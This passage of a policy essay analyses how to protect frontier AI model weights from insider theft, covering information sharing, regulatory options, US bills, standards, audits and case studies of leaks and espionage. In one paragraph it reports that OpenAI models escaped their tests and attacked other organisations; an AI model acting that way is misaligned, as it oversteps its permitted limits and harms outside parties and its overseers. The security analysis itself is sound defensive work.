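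Gekker and colleagues recommend a dedicated centre for AI companies, modelled on those that banks, energy companies and hospitals already use to exchange warnings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinates some leading developers, but not all take part, and it lacks a structured system for sharing operational details. The new centre would prioritise speed and usefulness over completeness. After the hypothetical theft, for example, it could tell members within hours which kind of transfer the engineer had used and how it appeared in the logs, without revealing anything about the model.

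Competitors that exchange information may face problems under antitrust law, and contracts with customers or suppliers may forbid them to disclose an incident. The centre would need clear rules that separate security information from commercial information, and probably some legal protection for reports made in good faith. It would also have to deal with companies that read others' warnings but never send their own. Gekker and colleagues suggest charging membership fees or making access depend on reporting.

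Another proposal is to remove identifying details from the reports. This works less well for frontier developers than for banks, because there are so few frontier developers that members could often guess which one had lost a model. Strict limits on what members may do with a warning would protect the victim better. Even so, a developer might hesitate to report a breach if the engineer it suspected had just taken a job with another member, even though that member would need to know most urgently.

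Governments could share warnings with one another too. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. The United States would have a good reason to sign one, since the European AI Office, unlike California, would be entitled to a report of the hypothetical theft.

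## Who should set and enforce the rules?

A shared warning helps other developers only after a safeguard has failed somewhere. To prevent such failures, someone has to decide which safeguards developers must have and check that they work. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) examines how other American industries do this and sets out four options for AI, ranging from a new federal regulator to voluntary cooperation. Current American policy is near the voluntary end.

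### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues count seven compliance regimes, though they list eight. The eight cover chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and two groups of government contractors. The federal government runs most of them. The payment-card industry runs its own, and the electricity industry writes standards that the government approves and enforces.

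According to the study, a regime needs a body with enough authority and skilled staff, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Companies are more likely to ignore the rules if any of these is weak. For example, the electricity industry's standards were voluntary until Congress changed the law in 2005, and some companies didn't follow them. The health-records regulator has the authority but lacks staff, and at one point had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations.

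The requirements can prescribe a method or an outcome. A method rule such as "Two people must approve every copy of the weights" is easy to audit, but companies may comply and give security no further thought. An outcome rule such as "Prevent a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights" lets a developer choose the best method, but the auditor then has to judge whether that method is good enough. Most of the regimes use both kinds of rule.

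Screening at chemical plants was a modest success. High-risk plants had to have staff and visitors checked against the government's terrorist watchlist, and the checks found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. That number comes from the agency that ran the programme, and a suspected link doesn't prove that anyone planned an attack. But the plants couldn't have searched the watchlist themselves, so private background checks couldn't have replaced the government's. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023.

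The Defense Department let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but in 2019 its auditors checked a sample and found contractors that lacked multi-factor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment. Most of what the public knows about security at AI developers also comes from the companies' own statements, so the failure of self-certification at the Defense Department is a good reason to want independent checks.

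### Four options for AI

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would give a body in the Commerce Department the power to regulate developers' security. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would need an approved security plan and undergo regular audits and penetration tests, in which authorised hackers try to break in. They would have to report serious incidents, including data theft, within 72 hours. Fines for the worst violations might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach that limit after 78 days. The regulator could also halt training until the developer fixed the problem.

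Authorisation for federal use would work through government contracts. Agencies could use a model only if its developer had passed an independent assessment, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data. A developer that stopped complying would lose its authorisation, but one that didn't sell to the government could ignore the scheme.

Under industry certification, a consortium of developers would write the standards, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. Under the last option, self-regulation with public help, each company would choose its own safeguards, and the government would offer technical standards, threat intelligence, penetration tests and help with vetting staff.

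Mitch and colleagues rate how well each option minimises the burden on industry. The table reverses those ratings, so "high" in the last column means a heavy burden.

| Option | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
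| Self-regulation with public help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements based on the case studies, published literature and 17 interviews. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that public data on security performance is too limited to show which kind of regime protects best. A "high" rating for security therefore means that a regulator could set and enforce strict rules, not that companies under such a regime have suffered fewer thefts.

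The security ratings also depend heavily on how many companies each option covers, which already affects the compliance ratings. The government-enforced option gets the highest security rating, but its rules aim for RAND's SL3 and SL4, while the option for federal use demands the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle secret data. A developer that worked for intelligence agencies would thus face a stricter standard under the lower-rated option. The study is also inconsistent about industry certification, calling it a low burden in one comparison and a moderate one in another.

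The order of the options is still plausible, especially for compliance, because a company can't opt out of a law. But a government can use more than one option. It could begin with its own contracts, which require no new legislation, and later make the same standard compulsory for the largest developers. It could also let the industry write the standard and then enforce that standard by law, as it does for the electricity grid.

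### The case for light rules

People who favour light rules argue that developers already have a strong reason to guard their model weights, which are their most valuable asset. The leading companies have the money and expertise to do so, and they understand their own systems better than a regulator could. Several have published security frameworks without a law requiring it. An industry body can also revise its standards as attacks change, whereas the government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

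Strict rules would also favour large companies. Small defence contractors, especially those with fewer than 50 staff, say that security requirements keep them out of government work, and AI start-ups could have the same problem. Chinese competitors might not face similar rules, so slowing American developers could let them take the lead. No security failure at an AI company has yet caused a disaster like those that led to regulation elsewhere, and some people doubt that one will. In 2023 Meta's chief AI scientist called fears that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

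Self-interest gives a developer reason to prevent its own losses, but not the public's. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and the public $20 billion. A safeguard that cuts the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $20 million to the developer and $220 million to the developer and the public combined. If the safeguard costs $50 million, the developer has no financial reason to buy it. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a company that spends more time on security than its rivals may release its models later.

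The objection about start-ups is a good reason to limit strict rules to a few companies. The RAND study's outline starts the middle tier at 10²³ calculations, a thousandth of the top tier's threshold, so yearly audits could fall on developers whose models few thieves would want. Competition with China is a reason for security rules as well as against them, because although security slows research, the theft of a frontier model could give a Chinese competitor years of American work at once.

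### Where American policy stands

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an external auditor should check again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

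The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The external audit goes further than ordinary self-regulation, but the companies still have to agree on standards for the auditors to apply. The controls in Mascellino's account cover what models do, but not which staff can reach the weights or whether a company must tell the government about a theft. A company could therefore do everything Mascellino lists and still let hundreds of engineers copy its best model. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

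A presidential memorandum from June deals more directly with theft. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it directs agencies to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, and calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies. This fits the RAND study's fourth option because the instructions are for government agencies. For instance, agencies can offer a developer intelligence about a planned theft, but the developer decides what to do with it.

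Congress is considering three proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The version that she and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July made unauthorised access to model weights reportable within 72 hours, even if nobody was harmed. Under that version, the company in the hypothetical theft would have had to report by 9 a.m. on May 16, 2027. Larger developers would also have needed an annual independent audit. But the July version gave the government no power to demand documents after an incident, so investigators would have had to rely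 on what the company chose to tell them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A regulator could use the approval process to ask about security, but protection against insiders has to begin when the weights first exist. Staff may already have used the model for weeks by the time of the review, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview.

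The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could check every day whether engineers follow the access rules, which an annual audit can't do. They would also become insiders, so the government would have to vet them and limit their access. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is a different problem from an engineer stealing a model. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

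All three proposals resemble the government-enforced option, but each would need detailed security requirements to work like the regimes in the RAND study. A regulator that can only block a model has no milder response to a company that gives too many people access to the model's weights.

### Which standards could a rule cite?

A law can refer to a technical standard instead of listing controls itself, and experts can then update the standard without a vote in Congress. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes many of these standards, published SP 800-239, a draft on AI data centres, in 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, says the draft covers insider threats and recommends least privilege, continuous verification of users and devices, and confidential computing. It also warns that attackers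 could intercept data when a company trains one model across several sites.

NIST's draft SP 800-239 is voluntary, but earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts, and this one could too. Its discussion of security measures emphasises data centre operators more than model owners. That emphasis would help cover cloud staff, whom developers' own policies may not clearly cover. But the draft leaves out personnel, buildings and the site perimeter, which NIST plans to address in a related initiative. A rule that cited only this draft would therefore require tight access controls but not vetting of the people who have access. NIST accepted comments until September 25.

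RAND's security levels could fill some of the gaps. Mitch and colleagues suggest basing the minimum controls for every covered developer on SL3. If one 2026 estimate is right that frontier companies are already broadly at SL3, such a rule would mainly raise weaker companies to that level and keep the others from falling below it. The draft SL5 standard is much more demanding and makes more sense as a later goal.

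An SL3 standard would need to be more precise than the description of SL3. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 security measures in SL2 to SL4 with five existing standards and guides, and found several that none of those documents specifies in detail. These include monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights, staging attempts to steal them, and vetting investors. An auditor can't fairly fail a company for poor monitoring until the standard specifies which interactions the company must record and how quickly it must respond.

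NIST standards take time to write because the agency normally consults widely and seeks consensus. It has started a pilot project to produce early drafts faster, but a hasty standard might oblige companies to use methods that soon prove inadequate. A sensible compromise would be to make established controls such as two-person approval compulsory first, and to test newer ones such as hardware egress limits in pilot projects.

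### How could an outsider check?

An auditor can compare a developer's security plan with its practice by reading access logs, interviewing engineers and asking for a list of exceptions. But audits vary in quality. In the payment-card industry, researchers found that some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws still got certificates. Under the federal-use option in the RAND study, the developer would choose its own assessor from an accredited list. Having the regulator assign the assessor would be better, because an assessor who wants the developer to hire them again has a reason to be lenient.

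Penetration tests give more direct evidence because they show whether the testers reach the weights. Mitch and colleagues recommend offering developers the government's own testers, who can use classified knowledge of how foreign states operate. These testers can also spend longer on a test. One government team spent eight months testing a federal agency, while commercial tests usually take two or three. But the agency that ran this test lost some of its testers in early 2025, and government teams already have more requests than they can easily handle.

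A developer may not want government hackers in its network, where they could see trade secrets or find faults that lead to new regulation. The RAND study suggests starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the testers work openly with the company's defenders. These exercises build trust but don't show whether the defenders would notice an unexpected attack, so secret tests should follow. To measure protection against insiders, the testers should start with an ordinary engineer's laptop and permissions. Delaney and colleagues would add scenarios in which a foreign intelligence service helps the insider.

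Audits and tests happen occasionally, and access can change the week after. Delaney and colleagues therefore propose that developers report to regulators at least every three months on the risks from models they use internally, and send an update within 14 days if a change undermines the company's earlier argument that its internal use is safe. The reports would include an annex on insiders, kept confidential because details of vetting and monitoring could help a thief.

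The annex would give the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level of access, and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters. It would also cover security violations, whether or not anyone meant harm, and the results of penetration tests.

| Type of access | People in March | People in June |
|---|---|---|
| Sending requests to the internal model | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Training the model further | 300 | 320 |
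| Reading or copying the weights | 40 | 95 |
| Using a version with reduced filters | 150 | 160 |

The staff grew by about a tenth, but the number of people who can copy the weights more than doubled. The company may have a good explanation, such as a move to a new data centre. The regulator can ask how many of the 95 people with access used it during the quarter. If only 12 did, the other 83 probably have standing privileges they don't need, and the company is breaking the rule of least privilege regardless of its policy.

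Counting only people can mislead the regulator, because a company could cut its count from 95 to 20 by giving the work to AI agents with the same access. Delaney and colleagues cover the permissions of AI models in a separate part of the report, so the regulator should read the two together. A company can also unknowingly report a wrong number if, for example, a setting has given thousands of contractors access to an unfiltered model. Inspectors should therefore check a sample of the figures against the access system's records.

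Delaney and colleagues warn that reports can't replace technical safeguards and are useful only if regulators can assess them. A regulator with a few good security engineers could assess the reports from frontier developers, because there are far fewer of these developers than health-care organisations.

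## Would these safeguards have stopped the known cases, and what do they cost?

A regulator who learns that 95 people can copy a model's weights still has to decide which safeguards to demand. Two criminal cases, neither involving model weights, give some evidence about which ones would help. In one, a jury convicted a Google engineer of stealing documents about AI computing. In the other, prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, but no court has yet decided whether he did it.

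### The Google documents

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google with access to confidential files about its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and the network cards that carry data between them. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

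The March 2024 indictment alleged that Ding pasted text from internal files into the notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. A tool that looks for the fingerprint of a known file would have found no match. He averaged about six pages a day, so a detector for unusually large downloads probably wouldn't have reacted either. An egress limit wouldn't have stopped files this small.

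Software that blocked uploads from work computers to personal storage accounts would have had a much better chance of stopping him. Narrower access might have reduced the loss, since an engineer who works on one of these systems usually doesn't need the design documents for the others. A background check at hiring would probably have missed him, because he was already working at Google when his dealings with the Chinese companies began.

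According to the indictment, Google got a warning in early December 2023, when it noticed a separate upload by Ding. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched his older network activity only at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. That was about 19 months after the first upload, and he had already resigned. A full search after the first alert could have exposed the earlier uploads before he downloaded them, so a better response to the alert would have helped more in this case than a better detector.

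In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge acquitted him of espionage because the evidence didn't prove that he meant to help the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Business Today (2026) reports a sentence of 12 months less a day for the remaining counts, with more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers had argued at trial that the documents weren't trade secrets.

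The judge's description helped Ding, but it should worry security teams. If a disorganised thief could copy files for almost a year at a company with Google's resources, a careful one could presumably do it for longer. The sentence may not deter many people either, especially those who expect to raise millions from investors.

### The recorder in the conference room

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025 and had no authority to enter the executive conference room or attend meetings there. Prosecutors allege that he hid an encrypted audio recorder there, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI believes someone installed it around September 28, 2026, and its staff found it two days later.

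Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) gives more details from the complaint. Between August 17 and September 16, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal tool where executives met and where outside partners usually held meetings. Someone then used a chatbot account linked to his spouse to ask how to build a recorder and encrypt its memory card. On October 5, prosecutors say, he entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second recorder in a bag that also held his wallet and ID. His lawyer says the allegations appear "wholly out of character". OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

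The motive is still in dispute. According to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI project. Prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that the judge refused bail in October but allowed his release in November on a $1 million bond. The judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors say they are still investigating.

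If the allegations are true, no control on model weights would have detected the recorder. Whoever planted it could collect it by hand, without using the company's network. Even if it sent its recordings over the network, an hour of compressed speech takes up only about 14 megabytes. A locked door with a badge reader would have been more useful. The visit on October 5 doesn't prove that the room was open to everyone, because OpenAI had already found the first recorder and may have been watching to see who came back.

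Two days is a short time to find a hidden device. If OpenAI's staff search the room regularly, they would probably find the next one about as fast. If they found this one by luck, it could have stayed there for months.

The questions to the internal tool could have given an earlier warning, because the first came six weeks before the recorder. But employees look up meeting rooms all the time, so a useful alert would have to single out people who ask repeatedly about executive meetings they have no reason to attend. It would be simpler for the tool to refuse such questions. An assistant that searches everyone's calendars for any employee gives the whole company access that only a few executive assistants used to have.

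### Contractors and departing staff

Contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks when Anthropic found out. Anthropic responded in 90 minutes, so a faster response could have made almost no difference. A key that expired within a day, or worked only from approved machines, would have shut the contractors out much sooner.

Staff who are about to leave may also take files. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files to a personal system before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Like Ding's download, the alleged copying came before the resignation, so cutting off access when someone gives notice would have been too late. An employer can still review the person's recent activity before their last day, while it has their laptop and some chance of recovering the files.

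The table adds the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, where the weights themselves got out.

| Case | Access held | Taken or sought | Time until noticed | Most useful safeguard | Safeguard that would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer | Internal design documents | Over 2,000 pages on chips and data centres | About 19 months | Block on uploads to personal accounts | Egress limit |
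| OpenAI engineer (alleged) | Offices and internal tools, but not the room | Executives' conversations | About 2 days | Locked room and regular searches | Two-person approval for weights |
| Contractors at Anthropic's vendors | A data collection platform | Use of an unreleased model | Roughly 2 weeks | Short-lived key tied to approved machines | Vetting of Anthropic's own staff |
| Researchers given LLaMA | A full copy of the weights | The weights, which someone published | About a week after release | Access through an interface instead of files | Approval of each user |

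Most of the useful safeguards in the table are cheap and old. The expensive ones can still be worthwhile, because the table includes only cases that somebody noticed, and a foreign intelligence service would probably be harder to notice than any of the people in it. But developers should restrict uploads and lock their meeting rooms before they build secure enclaves.

### OpenAI's shared code

Several former OpenAI employees weren't surprised by the recorder, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

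OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone who could read the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job. A thief might once have struggled to find anything valuable in such a dense repository, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and Slack, a workplace messaging service.

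OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said that the shared repository doesn't contain the model weights or other critical model details, and that the company has restricted access to sensitive research. One of Reuters's five sources confirmed the restriction. A spokesperson said that OpenAI invests heavily in protection against insiders, and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job".

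The former employees and OpenAI could both be right. The sources are anonymous, and some of what they describe may be out of date. But OpenAI's reply was mostly about what the shared repository leaves out, while the complaint was about how many people could read what was in it. An algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines long, so a repository without weights could still contain much of what a competitor wants.

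In August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face breach, senior executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. This was before anyone had found the recorder.

### How layers combine

A developer would normally use several safeguards together. Suppose, for illustration, that prevention stops 80% of attempted thefts and detection catches half of the rest in time to stop them. Then 10% of attempts (20% × 50%) succeed.

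This assumes that nobody can switch off both layers. An administrator who can do so will succeed every time. If such people make a share *q* of all attempts, the overall success rate is *q* + (1 − *q*) × 10%. When they make one attempt in 20, the rate rises from 10% to 14.5%. When they make one in nine, it reaches 20%, the same as with prevention that nobody could disable and no detection. Dividing control of the two layers between separate teams can therefore lower the success rate as much as adding the second layer does.

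The layers can also fail together without any sabotage. Thefts that get past prevention are likely to be the cleverer ones, which are harder to detect. In Canale's simulation, the monitoring system detected only 17% of attacks of types its rules didn't cover. At that rate, even if every detection came in time, about 17% of attempts would succeed instead of 10%.

Most importantly, a thief can try again. Each attempt has an 80% chance of being blocked, a 10% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of being detected. If a blocked attempt has no consequences, the thief continues until an attempt succeeds or is detected, and so eventually succeeds half the time. Blocking then only delays the result. If the company identifies the thief after half of all blocked attempts, the chance of eventual success falls to about 17%, and if it does so after every blocked attempt, to 10%. Sending an alert when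 a control blocks something costs little, and few other changes would help as much.

### Do access controls reduce actual losses?

Comparing losses at frontier developers with and without strict access controls would take far too long to show whether the controls work, because there are few developers and serious thefts are rare. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of a serious theft each year, and strict controls halve it. Five developers with strict controls would expect one theft every four years between them, and five without would expect one every two years. Researchers would need roughly a century of records to distinguish the two groups reliably.

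The comparison could also mislead. A company with good logs discovers thefts that a careless company misses, so the safer company may report more of them. Companies also tighten their controls after an incident, which would make strict controls look like a cause of theft.

The evidence for frontier developers is therefore mostly indirect. The rankings by Gekker and colleagues and the ratings by Mitch and colleagues reflect expert judgement, not measured losses. Simulated attacks do produce figures, but for invented companies.

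A developer could get better evidence by staging thefts. If 15 of 25 staged thefts succeed before it introduces a new control and 5 of 25 succeed afterwards, the drop is unlikely to be luck. It would learn which control helped and how long its staff took to respond. The testers would still differ from real insiders, who have years to learn the system and friends who trust them. But such a test could have shown Google that a slow leak to a personal account would go unnoticed.

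### What security costs

The best cost measurements are for confidential computing. A company that spends $5 billion a year on chips to serve its models would need to spend about $100 million more to make up for a 2% loss of throughput, which is typical of a well-configured system. With standard software and no adjustments, the loss would be nearer 35% and the extra cost about $2.7 billion. Affording this protection therefore depends largely on having engineers who can configure it.

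Those engineers have other work to do. If OpenAI had 400 production engineers who each cost $500,000 a year, moving a quarter of them would cost $50 million a year in pay, and the company would lose whatever they would otherwise have built. These numbers are invented, but for a company of this size the lost work probably matters more than the pay.

Access controls also take up researchers' time, and the amount depends mainly on how many people they cover. If 1,000 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day to requests and waiting, the company loses the equivalent of 31 full-time staff. If only the 40 people who can copy weights need approval, twice a week each, and every request takes ten minutes each from the requester and the approver, the total is 27 hours a week, less than one full-time job. The complaint that security slows research is therefore much more convincing for controls on code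 and ideas than for controls on weights.

Splitting up a shared repository has drawbacks that are harder to measure. Engineers reuse one another's code and sometimes notice mistakes in other teams' projects. If each team can read only its own part, several teams may solve the same problem separately, and nobody may notice a flaw that spans two projects. A developer could reduce these drawbacks by keeping ordinary tools open to everyone and restricting only the code that reveals how it trains its best models.

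Confidentiality rules can also discourage people from raising concerns. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information, and that the researchers deny wrongdoing. Whoever is right, such a dispute may make colleagues more careful about what they write down and whom they consult. This could harm security as well as safety research, because employees were the ones who warned OpenAI's leaders about its weaknesses.

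Foreign staff may also come under suspicion because of their nationality. The two criminal cases involve a Chinese and a Saudi engineer, and officials described both as matters of national security. But the judge set aside Ding's espionage convictions, and the complaint against Alfozan doesn't allege spying. Two cases are far too few to justify treating whole nationalities as suspects, and every useful safeguard in the table would work regardless of a person's nationality.

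### Speed against security

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. For example, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped their tests and attacked other organisations. Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so the company could release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

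"Can't" is too strong, since OpenAI later moved a quarter of its production engineers to security and Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. Both companies gave up some speed when they thought the risk was high enough. DePue is more convincing about everyday decisions, where a delay is certain and visible but a theft may not happen or may never be discovered.

The opposing argument is that a theft can reduce a developer's lead by more than the safeguards do. Suppose controls take 15 minutes of every researcher's eight-hour day, or about 3%, and slow the company by the same proportion, or 11 days a year. Suppose also that the company is six months ahead of a rival and a theft would erase that lead. Measured only in days of lead, the controls are worth having if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 6 percentage points.

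| Company's lead | Break-even reduction with a 3% slowdown | Break-even reduction with a 10% slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 percentage points | 40 percentage points |
| 6 months | 6 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| 12 months | 3 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

By this measure, light controls could easily be worthwhile for a company with a long lead, while heavy ones would be justified only if the risk of theft were very high. A company only slightly ahead has less to lose from a theft and more reason to hurry, so the self-interested case for controls weakens as the lead shrinks.

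The table probably overstates what a theft costs the company, since a stolen model soon becomes outdated and the thief may not learn how to build the next one. But it leaves out the harm to everyone else if criminals or a hostile state use the model.

The slowdown also hurts a company most when its competitors don't share it. If every leading developer had to accept the same 3% slowdown, none would lose ground to the others, though all could lose ground to a foreign rival without such rules. Public money could pay for measures that protect the country but no single company can justify commercially. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked such partnerships between government and AI companies sixth in importance, well above background checks.
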